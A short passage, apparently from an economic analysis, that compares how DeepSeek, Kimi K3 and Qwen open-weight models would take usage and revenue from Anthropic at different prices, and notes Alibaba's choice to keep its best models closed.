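Anthropic would lose nearly all the work to DeepSeek's model but keep three-quarters of the money, whereas it would lose most of both to Kimi K3. The calculation leaves out input tokens and the possibility that lower prices would lead people to use many more tokens. But it explains why a Chinese model sold at $15 was a greater threat to American revenue than one sold at $0.87, even though the cheaper model ranks higher by tokens.

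Chinese labs wouldn't receive all of the cheap model's share either, since these three models all have open weights and other companies can host them. Alibaba avoided that problem by keeping its best models closed in April and again in November, but those models gave up the free distribution that had made Qwen the most downloaded model family in the world.
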